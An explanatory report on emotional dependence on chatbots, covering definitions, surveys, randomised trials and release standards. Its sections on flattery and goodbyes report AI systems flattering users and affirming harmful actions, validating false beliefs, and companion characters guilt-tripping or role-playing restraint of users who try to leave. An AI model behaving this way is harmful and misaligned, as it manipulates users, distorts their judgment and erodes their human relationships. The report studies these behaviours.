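# Emotional dependence on conversational AI and safety standards for its release

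## What emotional dependence on a chatbot means

Emotional dependence on a chatbot is a pattern of use in which a person turns to a conversational AI system for comfort or company, and the habit has become compulsive, crowded out other sources of support, or weakened the person's judgment. People were already confiding in machines in the 1960s, when a program called ELIZA imitated a therapist by following scripted patterns, though its limits were easy to spot. Today's chatbots run on large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to produce fluent replies, and many retain information from earlier conversations. They can keep up a conversation for months and reply at any hour. Some users treat them as friends, confidants or romantic partners. Regulators and companies therefore face the question of what a provider should have to show before it releases such a system.

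### Reliance, dependence and harm

*From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines emotional reliance as how much a person turns to an AI for comfort and for help in managing feelings. Calming down after an argument by typing about it to a chatbot is emotional reliance, and there is nothing inherently wrong with it. Emotional dependence, which the paper calls emotional overreliance, is reliance that has become compulsive, exclusive or autonomy-reducing. It is compulsive when the user has trouble disengaging, exclusive when the user handles feelings mainly through the chatbot or puts it ahead of other people, and autonomy-reducing when the user hands important decisions over to it. Relational harm is a harmful effect of the relationship with the chatbot on the user's state of mind, a particular human relationship, or the user's social life as a whole.

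This definition sets no limit on hours or messages, because that would require somebody to decide how much emotional support is too much. In research on AI-assisted decisions, people overrely when they accept a wrong answer, but comfort can't be checked for correctness in the same way. Nguyen and colleagues instead look at the character of the reliance. A single message is seldom enough to identify dependence under this definition, because compulsion and exclusivity only show up over time.

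An invented example shows where emotional reliance, dependence and relational harm each begin. Daniel, 41, moves to a new city after a divorce and in January installs a chatbot to help with recipes and job applications. He opens it thirty times a day, but he is not yet emotionally reliant on it. Emotional reliance begins in March, when he starts telling it about his evenings because doing so helps him sleep. This may well be good for him, since he still phones his sister on Sundays and plays football on Thursdays. By June he is dependent. He has twice deleted the app and reinstalled it within hours, he takes his bad moods only to the chatbot, and he has turned down a job he wanted because its reply sounded doubtful. Any one of these changes would have met the definition of dependence. Relational harm begins in August, when the football team replaces him after a month of absences and his sister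 stops phoning after weeks of unanswered calls.

The difference between June and August is small. Going to the chatbot instead of his sister is a way of using it, while losing touch with her is a result. Keeping the two apart lets researchers test whether dependence leads to harm, which they couldn't do if harm were part of the definition. Either can also occur without the other. Someone might chat with a companion character twice a week, with no sign of compulsion, and still grieve for a month when the provider shuts it down. This is separation distress, which means sadness or anxiety at losing access to a chatbot or at a change in its behaviour.

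### What dependence is easily confused with

Frequent use is the sign most often mistaken for emotional dependence. A programmer may exchange hundreds of messages a day with a chatbot and not be upset when it goes offline, while someone who talks to one for ten minutes each night may be unable to sleep without it. Attachment is closer to dependence, but Nguyen and colleagues allow that affection or intimacy toward an AI can be meaningful without undermining a person's well-being or autonomy.

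Relying on AI for thinking is a separate problem from emotional dependence. A student who can no longer draft an essay without a chatbot depends on it for a skill, and may have no feelings about it. The LLM-D12 questionnaire scores dependence for tasks separately from dependence on the relationship. One person can have both, as Daniel did when he let a chatbot he confided in do his thinking about a job decision.

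Chatbot-related delusions are a separate problem from emotional dependence. They are false beliefs that conversations with a chatbot feed or fail to correct, such as the belief that a hidden power is sending the user messages through it. They can develop in people who don't rely on the chatbot for comfort, and most people who do rely on one don't have them. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives separate estimates for the two problems. The company found possible signs of mental health emergencies related to psychosis or mania in about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, and noted that some users fall into more than one of its categories.

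Emotional dependence on a chatbot is not a recognised diagnosis. The two main catalogues of mental disorders, the World Health Organization's ICD-11 and the American Psychiatric Association's DSM-5-TR, include gambling disorder but not chatbot dependence. Clinicians therefore have no agreed cut-off for it, and anyone counting cases must choose a definition, which is partly why published figures differ.

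### Companions and general-purpose assistants

An AI companion is a chatbot that its maker designs or sells for a lasting social or emotional relationship. Researchers most often study Replika and Character.AI. A general-purpose assistant, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, is sold for many tasks, from writing code to planning a holiday. The distinction depends on the maker's intent, and users can use either kind of chatbot for other purposes.

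*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,028 UK adults, chosen to match the census, before enrolling them in a randomised trial. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year; 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Only 5% had used AI made for companionship, while 68% had used general-purpose AI. These last two figures are probably percentages of the people who had sought company or support, since only a third of the whole sample had done so. Either way, a rule that covered only companion apps would miss most of the emotional use.

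The products are also converging. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models from 2023 to 2025 and found a steady rise in relationship-seeking behaviour, meaning conduct that builds a bond, such as claiming feelings or showing investment in the user. Companion apps, in turn, are not used only for companionship, since many people use them to write fiction. Nguyen and colleagues started with 155 Replika and Character.AI transcripts and set aside 41 because they contained only role-played stories.

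### How common it is

Estimates of emotional chatbot use vary several-fold depending on how the question is worded. In recent US surveys cited by Nguyen and colleagues, 4% of adults used chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice. Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) used a broader measure and found that 27% of US adults online have social interactions with systems such as ChatGPT. Half of these social users discuss personal problems with the chatbot and 31% consider it a friend, but 59% would rather talk with friends or family, according to the university's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’*. In Australia, YouGov found in 2026 that 15% of people had shared personal thoughts or feelings with a chatbot.

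The shares are higher among young people. Gallup worked with the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital to survey about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Few seem deeply absorbed in AI companionship. In most countries, young people were more likely to rate theirs as medium than as high or low, although almost half of the Australians with AI friends gave a high rating, compared with 12% in Poland. Around 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship.

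An Ipsos BVA poll of 3,800 people aged 11 to 25 in France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland found that nearly half had discussed intimate or personal matters with a chatbot, according to Reuters' *Young Europeans turn to AI chatbots for emotional support, survey shows*. About 51% found it easy to discuss mental health and personal issues with a chatbot, compared with 68% for friends, 61% for parents and 37% for a psychologist. In the United States, the research institute RAND found that the share of adolescents and young adults who ask chatbots for advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed had risen from about 13% in early 2025 to 19% in a later survey, according to AAPP's *Around 1 In 5 Young People Use AI Chatbots For Mental Health*.

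Gallup also found more loneliness among people who used AI as a friend. This is a correlation at a single point in time, and Gallup's researchers say they cannot tell whether lonely people turn to AI, whether AI companionship changes people's social lives, or whether something else explains both. National trends do not show which explanation is right either. In Australia, YouGov found that loneliness fell from 39% to 29% between September 2025 and May 2026, while personal use of chatbots grew.

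All of these surveys measure reliance or something milder. The most useful figure for dependence comes from OpenAI, which estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, and 0.03% of messages, showed "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment". This is close to a measure of dependence, because OpenAI's criteria separate healthy engagement from signs of exclusive attachment at the expense of a user's relationships, well-being or obligations.

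A rate of 0.15% is about one user in 670. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so the technology newsletter Platformer put the number at 1.2 million people. By December 2026 the weekly total had passed 1.2 billion, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg story. At the 2025 rate, that would be 1.8 million people a week, though the rate may no longer hold, since both the models and their users have changed.

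The rate was also uncertain to begin with. OpenAI calls it an initial analysis that may change materially, and warns that with rare conditions even an accurate detector flags many people wrongly. In a hypothetical example, 1,500 users in a million are dependent, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging one in a thousand other users. It flags 1,350 dependent users and about 1,000 others, so the measured rate is 0.23% instead of 0.15%, and more than four in ten of the people flagged are mistakes. A detector that missed half the true cases and made no false alarms would give a rate of 0.075%. OpenAI's post gives no error rates for its own detector, so 1.8 million is best read as an order of magnitude. It is also a weekly count, and the number of people affected at some point in a year could be much larger.

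Figures for companion apps are much higher, but they use a different measure. Nguyen and colleagues applied their Taxonomy of Relational Risks, a checklist of behaviours and harms, to 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Replika and Character.AI. At least one behaviour relevant to dependence appeared in 63.2% of the conversations (72), and observable relational harm appeared in 10.5% (12). One such behaviour does not make a user dependent, so these are not rates of dependence. People who volunteer their chat histories may also differ from those who keep them private. The figures suggest that the behaviours are much more common than the harm, at least the harm visible in a transcript.

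### Risk classes and three example products

A product's risk class is a category that sets how much evidence and oversight it needs, and it often determines whether a company may release the product. A bandage and a pacemaker are both medical devices, but a maker can sell ordinary bandages largely on its own declaration that they meet the rules, while a pacemaker first needs clinical evidence and outside review. The class can also determine who checks the maker's claims, which tests must come before the sale, who may buy the product, and how closely the maker must watch for harm afterwards. Regulators usually assign it by asking what the product is for, who will use it and how bad the harm could be. Chatbots are hard to classify because people use them for more than their stated purpose and because the evidence comes slowly. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues,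 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for general-purpose AI: rules that come too early may entrench measures that do not work, and waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed. Risk classes partly address this by letting regulators demand strong evidence early for the products that could do the most damage and ask less of the rest.

Three invented products will serve as test cases for classification.

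Product A, a romantic companion app for adults, has two million weekly users. Users pay a monthly fee and talk by voice with a character they choose. The character remembers past conversations, talks about its own feelings and greets the user by a pet name. The app's maker markets it as a way to have a lasting relationship, so emotional reliance is the intended use.

Product B is a general-purpose assistant with memory and 400 million weekly users. The maker advertises it for work, study and everyday questions without mentioning companionship, but some users confide in it every night. At OpenAI's rate of 0.15%, about 600,000 users would show heightened attachment in a given week. Product A would reach that number only if 30% of its users showed heightened attachment.

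Product C is a shop's customer service bot. It tracks parcels, arranges refunds and keeps no memory of the customer after the chat closes. It may run on the same language model as Product B and so could reply warmly to a customer who mentions a terrible week, but the shop has instructed it to keep to orders and returns.

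## How reliance on a chatbot forms

Daniel installed his chatbot for recipes and job applications and only started confiding in it two months later. Many real users seem to come to confide in chatbots the same way. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares the process to a friendship at work, where two people collaborate for a while before one mentions something personal. On this account, emotional reliance often begins without the user deciding to seek comfort from a machine.

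### From a practical task to a habit

People tend to first confide in a chatbot while using it for another task. Someone who wants help with a tense email has to explain what the colleague did, and a patient preparing questions for a doctor may admit to being frightened. The chatbot can then respond to the feeling as well as the request, by validating it or suggesting a way to cope. Confiding in a chatbot also carries less social risk than confiding in a friend, who might be busy or judgmental. Some evidence for this pattern comes from an analysis of a Reddit community for people with AI companions, many of whom had not been looking for one. People who post there are not typical users, so the analysis can't show what share of emotional use starts this way.

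A chatbot's reply is often better than the user expected. Shi and colleagues cite studies in which people rated AI responses as more supportive than human ones, and they argue that this surprise changes later choices. A person who has found a chatbot consoling will consider using it the next time something goes wrong. Each good experience makes it easier to choose the chatbot again and harder to choose the alternatives, which Shi and colleagues call path dependence.

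People are likely to return to a chatbot when they are stressed. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) explains this with attachment theory, which psychologists first developed to describe the bond between infants and their caregivers. People under stress look for a figure who reliably makes them feel safe, and a chatbot that answers at three in the morning can fill that role. Repetition can then turn the search for comfort into a routine that people follow even without a crisis. In one set of interviews, 14 Replika users described daily sessions lasting from minutes to hours. Some kept the app open while they worked, and others opened it at lunch or before bed.

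In the last step, the user turns less to other people. Shi and colleagues report a 28-day study, run in collaboration with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for five minutes a day. Among those assigned personal topics, the preference for discussing personal issues with a human fell by 10.3% and the preference for an AI rose by 11.6%. The changes were 5.4% and 9.5% with open-ended conversations, and negligible with non-personal topics. Nobody had instructed the chatbot to provide emotional support. These results come from a questionnaire, and people who say they would rather talk to an AI may still turn to other people.

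What people use a chatbot for seems to matter more than how often they use it. In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) asked 114 US adults why they used AI. A year later, they measured problematic use, meaning use that is hard to control and interferes with the rest of life. People with stronger motives of any kind, including practical ones, scored higher. For practical motives, the link almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for whether people were by then using AI to manage their feelings. For social motives, emotional use accounted for 77% of the link and frequency of use for 22%, each analyzed separately.

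That result fits the idea of a drift from practical to emotional use, but it can't prove it. Suh and colleagues measured emotional use and problematic use in the same survey, so either could have come first. The two measures also overlap, because the problematic-use scale covers turning to a chatbot to relieve anxiety or helplessness. Few participants were in difficulty, with only seven scoring above the midpoint of that scale.

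One step doesn't always lead to the next. An earlier five-week experiment with the same people increased their attachment to the chatbot but did not measurably increase their self-reported dependence. The kind of product may matter too. De Freitas describes a study in which Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, while ChatGPT users ranked the assistant below all their human relationships. Product A's users would probably resemble Replika's, and most of Product B's would probably resemble ChatGPT's.

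### The Oxford and AI Security Institute trials

Observational studies can't separate the effect of a chatbot's behaviour from differences among the people who choose it. Kirk and colleagues, at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, avoided this problem by assigning the behaviour at random. They used a technique called a steering vector to vary relationship-seeking behaviour in small steps, as a drug trial varies a dose.

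A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, called activations, which pass through a series of layers. Kirk and colleagues assembled about 16,000 training examples for Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta. Each example contained one reply that sought a relationship with the user and one that avoided it. They then trained another list of numbers, called a steering vector, so that adding it to the activations at one layer made relationship-seeking replies more likely, and subtracting it made relationship-avoiding replies more likely. The activations *a* become *a* + λ*v*, where *v* is the steering vector and λ is the dose. The model behaves normally at λ = 0, is warmest and most personal at +1, and is cold and formal at −1.

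The trials used doses of −1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 and +1. In a calibration study, 297 people perceived relationship-seeking increase steadily with the dose, and the replies stayed coherent. Written instructions would have been simpler, but users can persuade a chatbot to ignore them. When simulated users asked models with written instructions to be less friendly, relationship-seeking scores dropped by about four points on a ten-point scale. The scores of steered models, tested at slightly stronger doses than the trials used, changed by less than a quarter of a point.

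In the main trial, 2,026 adults talked to one of the five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They were also randomly assigned to discuss either personal and emotional topics or UK policy debates, with a model that either could or could not draw on their earlier chats. In a second trial, 1,506 people from the same pool had a single conversation and answered the final questions a month later. Nearly nine in ten participants completed each trial.

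The table gives the main results, averaged over the month. Figures in all but the last row are differences in points on a 0-to-100 scale, and "n.s." means the difference was not statistically significant.

| Outcome | Relationship-seeking versus relationship-avoiding AI | Emotional versus political topics |
|---|---|---|
| Likeable | +7.4 | +2.1 |
| Engaging | +5.4 | +0.6 (n.s.) |
| Helpful | +0.2 (n.s.) | −4.3 |
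| Separation distress | +6.0 | +1.9 (n.s.) |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Reliance | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.8 | +7.4 |
| Emotional health, in standard deviations | −0.02 (n.s.) | −0.09 |

The reliance score was higher for participants who wanted to bring their problems to the AI outside the scheduled chats, followed its advice or used what it told them. The topic of conversation raised this score about three times as much as the chatbot's manner did, but manner had the clearer effect on separation distress. People could therefore still come to rely a good deal on a rather formal assistant if they brought their troubles to it.

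#### Liking fell while wanting grew

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the urge to have it again. The two usually rise and fall together, but in some addictions people keep seeking something they enjoy less and less.

In a study by Kirk and colleagues, participants rated relationship-seeking AI 11 points more engaging than relationship-avoiding AI after the first session. By the twentieth session the gap had narrowed to 4 points, partly because the relationship-seeking models had become less engaging and partly because participants had grown to like the relationship-avoiding ones. But separation distress, which the researchers measured each week by asking how sad participants felt when the conversations ended, rose by an average of 1.9 points a week, and faster with relationship-seeking models.

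Part of the explanation is that novelty wears off. It does in friendships too, but a growing sense of closeness makes up for it. In the trial, participants' feeling of being understood also declined, by 1.7 points a week, and faster with the warmer models. Participants were becoming more attached to the models while getting less of what people usually want from a relationship.

Most of the rise in separation distress came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. They may have noticed their attachment only then, or the question may have meant more once the loss was close. The goodbyes at the end of the study give some support to the first explanation. The researchers let everyone choose whether to say goodbye to their AI, which took extra time and was unpaid. After a month of conversations, 44% said goodbye, compared with 28% after a single conversation. Participants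 were not randomly assigned to the two trials, so the comparison is only suggestive. Within the main trial, people who used relationship-seeking models were not significantly more likely overall to say goodbye than those who used relationship-avoiding ones.

Participants varied widely around the averages. Liking and wanting both rose in 45% of participants and both fell in 19%. In 23%, liking fell while wanting rose, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a warning sign of dependency. They estimate that for every 20 people given a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more shows this pattern. The estimate rises to one more in every 12 when people discussing emotional topics with a relationship-seeking model are compared with people discussing politics with a relationship-avoiding one. But the group includes anyone whose liking trended down and wanting trended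 up, however slightly, and few of them would meet the definition of emotional dependence.

#### The effect peaked at a moderate dose

In these trials, liking, attachment and the wish for future AI companionship rose with the model's warmth up to about λ = 0.5, then fell. Dependence on most addictive substances, by contrast, increases with the dose. Kirk and colleagues suggest that a chatbot starts to seem false when it claims too much feeling or life experience, much as an almost human robot can be unsettling.

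The median model released in 2025 behaved like the steered model at λ = 0.27, and the trend was upwards, so ordinary chatbots were moving towards the dose with the largest effect. Because the effect peaks at an intermediate dose, making a chatbot slightly less warm may not make it safer. A company that turned an effusive companion down from λ = 1 to 0.5 might well make its users more attached. The trials tested only five doses, though, so they can't locate the peak exactly, and it may differ for other models or for people who chose a companion app.

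#### No benefit to psychological health

Before and after the month, participants completed standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, well-being, loneliness and social connection. Relationship-seeking AI made no detectable difference to emotional or social health. For emotional health, the estimated effect was −0.02 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.06), so a sizeable effect in either direction is unlikely. Participants felt slightly better immediately after talking to the warmer models, by about 3 points, but this improvement shrank over the month.

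People who discussed emotional topics ended with marginally worse emotional health than those who discussed politics. Compared with people in the single-conversation trial, the politics group did better and the emotional group did about the same. This suggests that the emotional group missed out on a benefit rather than being harmed, although people were again not randomly assigned to the two trials.

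#### What short, assigned conversations leave out

The trials may understate the effects on the heaviest users of companion apps, who talk for hours, when they choose and often when they are upset. Participants were paid to talk for a few minutes at a time on assigned topics. The trials could also overstate the effects on ordinary users, who can stop opening an app once it bores them, while paid participants keep coming back. Because every participant used AI, the trials compare the effects of different chatbot styles but provide little evidence about life without a chatbot. The model was also much smaller than the leading systems. The trials' main contribution is causal evidence that a chatbot's style modestly affects attachment within a month.

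### Flattery and warmth

Researchers call excessive agreement or flattery by an AI sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) is the fullest study of its effects on users. Across 11 leading models, AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when those actions involved deception or other harms. Three experiments with 2,405 people then tested how sycophantic advice affects those who receive it.

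A 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues describes two experiments. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds of chat with either a flattering or a non-flattering model. On seven-point scales, those who got the flattering model rated themselves about one point more in the right and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its replies 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. One possible reason for the change in their judgment is that the flattering model mentioned the other person less often. According to The Decoder, the effect was no weaker when the model had a more machine-like tone or when people were told that the reply came from an AI.

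Although an intention to return, stated after one conversation, is far from dependence, the experiments show how flattery could push someone toward it. Flattering replies make the chatbot more attractive and also make people less inclined to reconcile with others. A user who follows such advice for a year may end up with fewer people to confide in.

Makers may find it hard to add warmth without adding flattery. The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes and tell people what they want* (2026) describes how three researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute retrained five models to sound warmer and compared each with its original. Rocher and colleagues report that the warmer versions were up to 30% less accurate and 40% more likely to validate users' false beliefs. Kirk and colleagues saw the same link in their steering vector. As they raised λ from −1.5 to 1.5, the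 model's score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% to 89%.

### Emotional appeals at goodbye

De Freitas reports an audit of five major companion platforms that found emotional manipulation on all of them when users tried to leave. One character responded to a goodbye with "I exist solely for you, remember?" Another role-played grabbing the user by the wrist. These tactics significantly increased engagement when the researchers tested them on a sample of the general population.

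According to De Freitas, such messages appeal not only to the need for comfort but also to people's desire to look after those who seem distressed or vulnerable, so when a character acts hurt, leaving feels like neglect. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, quote a Replika user who knew the character was a program but still worried about what would happen to it if they could no longer talk to it. Knox and colleagues add that relationships with AI companions have no natural endpoint, so they end only if the user ends them.

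The audit shows that the tactics exist and can prolong a conversation. It is weaker evidence about dependence, since a person might stay for ten more minutes out of guilt or irritation and then delete the app. De Freitas predicts that guilt appeals will work best on people who are already attached, and that feeling responsible for the AI will draw them away from other people. Neither prediction has been tested yet. If both are right, Product A's users would be more exposed than Product B's, because Product A's character talks about its own feelings.

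### Memory, voice and constant availability

Memory may make users more attached to a chatbot, but the randomised evidence is unclear. A chatbot can seem caring when it follows up on a user's interview, and Shi and colleagues think memory accelerates attachment enough to justify limiting it in emotional conversations. In a randomised study by Kirk and colleagues, the model had access to earlier chats in half the conditions. 84% of participants with memory thought the model was personalised to them, against 33% of those without, but memory had no effect on how likeable, engaging or helpful they found it.

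Memory also seems to have had little effect on attachment. Kirk and colleagues report that it improved some aspects of the relationship over time but made no difference to most of their measures. On a 100-point scale from seeing the AI as a tool to seeing it as a friend, memory moved people about 3 points towards friend, while relationship-seeking behaviour moved them 14. Warm models may have made memory partly redundant, since users thought these models were more personalised even when the models had no access to earlier chats. A month of short sessions also produces little for a chatbot to remember, so the result may not apply to someone who has confided in the same companion for two years.

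There is less evidence about voice. In *Who profits when AI earns your trust?*, a paper for the European Policy Centre, Goutbeek (2026) cites a longitudinal study in which the psychological effects of chatbot use varied with voice, emotional tone and personalisation. This finding is a reason to test voice products separately from text ones, but it doesn't establish that voice makes people more dependent.

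There is a strong argument that constant availability encourages reliance on a chatbot, but little direct evidence. People often most want to talk when their friends are asleep or at work, and a chatbot is still available then. The conversation can also continue for as long as the user wants, because a chatbot doesn't tire of the subject. Nearly every chatbot is always available, so the effect is hard to isolate without a trial that makes some users wait.

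### Why training and revenue can reward these features

A chatbot can learn to make people dependent even if its developer doesn't intend it. Developers commonly ask people to judge a language model's replies, then train it to produce more of the kind they prefer. These judgments usually concern a single interaction, when warmth is most appealing. In the Kirk trials, relationship-seeking models had an 11-point advantage in engagement after one session, but it later shrank to 4. A developer who asked people only after the first session would have missed this decline. The relationship-seeking models were no more helpful than the others at either point. Flattery has the same advantage, since people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated flattering replies more highly even though those replies distorted their judgment.

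Revenue can add to the pressure. Advertising pays more when people stay longer and reveal more about themselves, and OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would show advertisements on ChatGPT's free tier. Goutbeek argues that attachment also locks customers in. People stay on a social network because their friends are there. Chatbot users don't have that reason to stay, but a user who has grown fond of a chatbot will be reluctant to switch. When OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model, protests from attached users led it to bring the model back within days.

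Incentives differ between products. The company behind Product A charges a monthly fee, so it gains nothing directly from an extra hour of conversation, and each reply costs it money to generate. But it gains if customers feel unable to cancel, so it has a reason to keep the guilt appeals. The company behind Product B earns most of its goodwill from the assistant's usefulness, and it could lose users if the assistant flatters them into bad decisions. An incentive doesn't prove what a company has done. Knox and colleagues cite XiaoIce, a companion chatbot whose makers explicitly optimised it for engagement, but for most products outsiders can't see what the training rewarded.

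### Who is more susceptible

Prior use and attitudes were the strongest predictors in the Kirk trials. Heavy users of AI scored about 11 points higher on both reliance and separation distress than people who had rarely or never used it, and 20 points higher on the wish for future AI companionship. People who were initially enthusiastic about warm, sociable AI often scored more than 15 points higher than sceptics. Religious participants showed more reliance and separation distress than secular ones, and ethnic minority participants showed more reliance than White participants.

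Some groups responded more strongly to AI in general. Kirk and colleagues ran 104 tests of whether any group was especially sensitive to the combination of a relationship-seeking model and emotional conversation, and no result remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Cheng and colleagues found that personality, demographics and attitudes to AI made little difference to the effect of flattery. A provider that protected only a few supposedly vulnerable groups would leave many others affected by the same features unprotected.

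Loneliness is the trait people most often associate with dependence, but the evidence on it is mixed. In the Kirk trials, people with poorer social health at the start found the AI less engaging, yet ended with a slightly stronger wish for AI companionship, about 3 points higher for each standard deviation of poorer social health. Suh and colleagues found almost no correlation between loneliness at the outset and problematic use a year later (0.03), but they did find a correlation when both were measured at the same time (0.29). This pattern could arise if heavy emotional use led to loneliness, or if a bad year led to both. With 114 people, the study could also have missed a modest effect of early loneliness.

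Liu, Shih and colleagues (2026), in *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*, surveyed 666 adults in China who used AI companions or other chatbots. People who found their AI more human-like, and who felt more accepted and free to be themselves with it, reported more dependence. Feeling accepted and free was somewhat more strongly linked to dependence among lonelier people. But this difference was not significant among the 583 people who used one of the five named companion platforms, where one would most expect it. The survey took place at a single point in time, and some of its questions overlap, since feeling that the AI understands one's emotions counted towards human-likeness, while feeling that it "really understands me as a person" counted towards dependence.

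None of these studies assigned loneliness at random, so even the ones that measured it in advance can only show that it correlates with later reliance. They also recruited only adults. De Freitas suggests that adolescents may be especially vulnerable to characters that act hurt, because adolescents' sensitivity to social cues develops before their impulse control. De Freitas also suggests that older people who have lost family or pets may be vulnerable to these characters because they have fewer others to care for. Both ideas are plausible but still need testing.

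## What reliance does to users' lives

Daniel left his football team and lost touch with his sister in the months after he began confiding in a chatbot. But he had also just divorced and moved to a new city, and either event could have isolated him on its own. Most research on how chatbots change people's lives has the same difficulty separating the chatbot's effects from those of other causes. Random assignment, as in the Kirk trials, avoids this problem, but few researchers have used it for more than a day or two, and most other studies are surveys.

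### Three randomised trials

Three trials followed people's loneliness and social lives for two to four weeks. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared different ways of using ChatGPT. This was the 28-day study by MIT and OpenAI in which people who discussed personal topics became more willing to confide in an AI. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) compared the companion app Replika with word games. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, a Stanford-led team (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) paid ChatGPT users to stop using it.

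| | Fang and colleagues | Guingrich and Graziano | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 981 people, average age 40 | 183 people aged 18 to 72, of whom 155 finished | 625 US ChatGPT users, of whom 500 finished |
| Length | 28 days | 21 days | 14 days |
| What chance decided | Text or one of two voices, and the type of topic | Replika or word games | 14 days without AI assistants, or one day |
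| Daily use | At least 5 minutes | At least 10 minutes | None during the assigned break |
| Comparison with not using a chatbot | No | Yes | Yes |
| Loneliness | Slightly lower with voice, slightly higher with personal topics | No significant difference | 0.10 standard deviations lower after the longer break |

#### Heavy use and loneliness in the MIT and OpenAI trial

Fang and colleagues divided participants among nine conditions. Participants used ChatGPT by text, through a professional-sounding voice, or through a more expressive and emotionally engaging one. Within each of these three groups, some chose their own topics, some received a daily personal prompt, such as what they were most grateful for, and some received a daily impersonal prompt, such as how historical events shaped modern technology.

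The assigned conditions made little difference. People who used either voice ended the month slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent than people who typed. Those given personal topics ended slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who chose their own. Personal topics also made people readier to confide in an AI. This is compatible with their lower dependence because the dependence questionnaire measured distress at separation and needing the chatbot, and a person can prefer to discuss a problem with a chatbot without feeling either.

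The trial's better-known result is that people who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier, socialised less, and scored higher on dependence and problematic use. But participants chose how long to talk, above a set minimum. They averaged 5.3 minutes a day, with individual averages ranging from one minute to almost 28. The researchers adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, so the result isn't just due to people who were already lonely talking more. Events during the month could still explain it. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week, for example, might well have talked to ChatGPT for longer and also become lonelier. The correlation therefore can't establish that a time limit would make anyone less lonely.

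Differences in time spent also complicate the comparison between voice and text. Participants who talked to the engaging voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, and those who typed averaged 4.4. Fang and colleagues adjusted for time spent when they estimated the effect of voice. But the voice probably lengthened the conversations, so this adjustment may leave out part of its effect. If longer use harms people, voice is less benign than the estimate suggests. The apparent advantages of voice also faded among people who used it more, and heavier users of the professional voice socialised less than comparable text users. The trial is a poor guide to the effects of Product A, whose customers may talk to their character for hours.

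Over the month, loneliness fell slightly across the whole sample, and so did time with other people. The study had no comparison group without a chatbot, so holidays or the season could account for both changes.

#### A companion app against word games

Guingrich and Graziano compared a group that chatted with Replika to one that played Wordle, Connections and a mini crossword. Both groups spent at least ten minutes a day typing alone on a device, in an app with rewards and a daily routine, so any difference between them probably came from the conversation. Participants sent in screenshots as proof and did the task on 6.6 days a week.

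After three weeks, the Replika group did not differ significantly from the other group in loneliness, social health (a score for belonging and satisfaction with one's social life), or how participants thought the activity had affected their relationships. This makes a large average effect unlikely. But with about 78 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.45 standard deviations or more. Zhao and colleagues later found an effect less than a quarter of that size.

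On days 7 and 14, Replika users did report a stronger wish for company, support or somebody to talk to than the word-game players (about 1.9 versus 1.5 on a five-point scale). The difference had disappeared by day 21. Talking to a companion may have made people want human company, or reminded them that they lacked it. But the questions did not specify a human, so some participants may have wanted more time with Replika.

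Users' own impressions also differed from the questionnaire scores. People who saw Replika as more human-like were much more likely to say it had improved their relationships with friends and family (correlations between 0.61 and 0.71), but their social health scores showed no such pattern. They may have noticed improvements that the questionnaire missed, or a companion they found lifelike may have made them feel their social lives were going better. Either way, a maker that offers user testimonials as evidence of benefit should also have to measure the benefit another way.

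#### Two weeks without AI assistants

Zhao and colleagues recruited people who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. A browser extension blocked more than 30 AI services for two weeks in one group and for one day in the comparison group. Because both groups lost access, it was harder for participants to guess what the researchers hoped to find.

Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group. This small effect would move a person from the middle of the range to about the 46th percentile if loneliness scores follow a bell curve. People in the two-week group also met others in person more often (0.18 standard deviations) and felt better supported (0.10). The gap in time spent socialising widened over the two weeks, but the average difference over that period was not statistically significant. Working hours did not change detectably, and neither did emotional state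 or general well-being, much as in the Kirk trials.

Two weeks after the break ended, the difference in loneliness persisted, at 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people who answered a follow-up survey. By then the two-week group said they were using AI less than the other group, but the groups' recorded ChatGPT use did not differ significantly.

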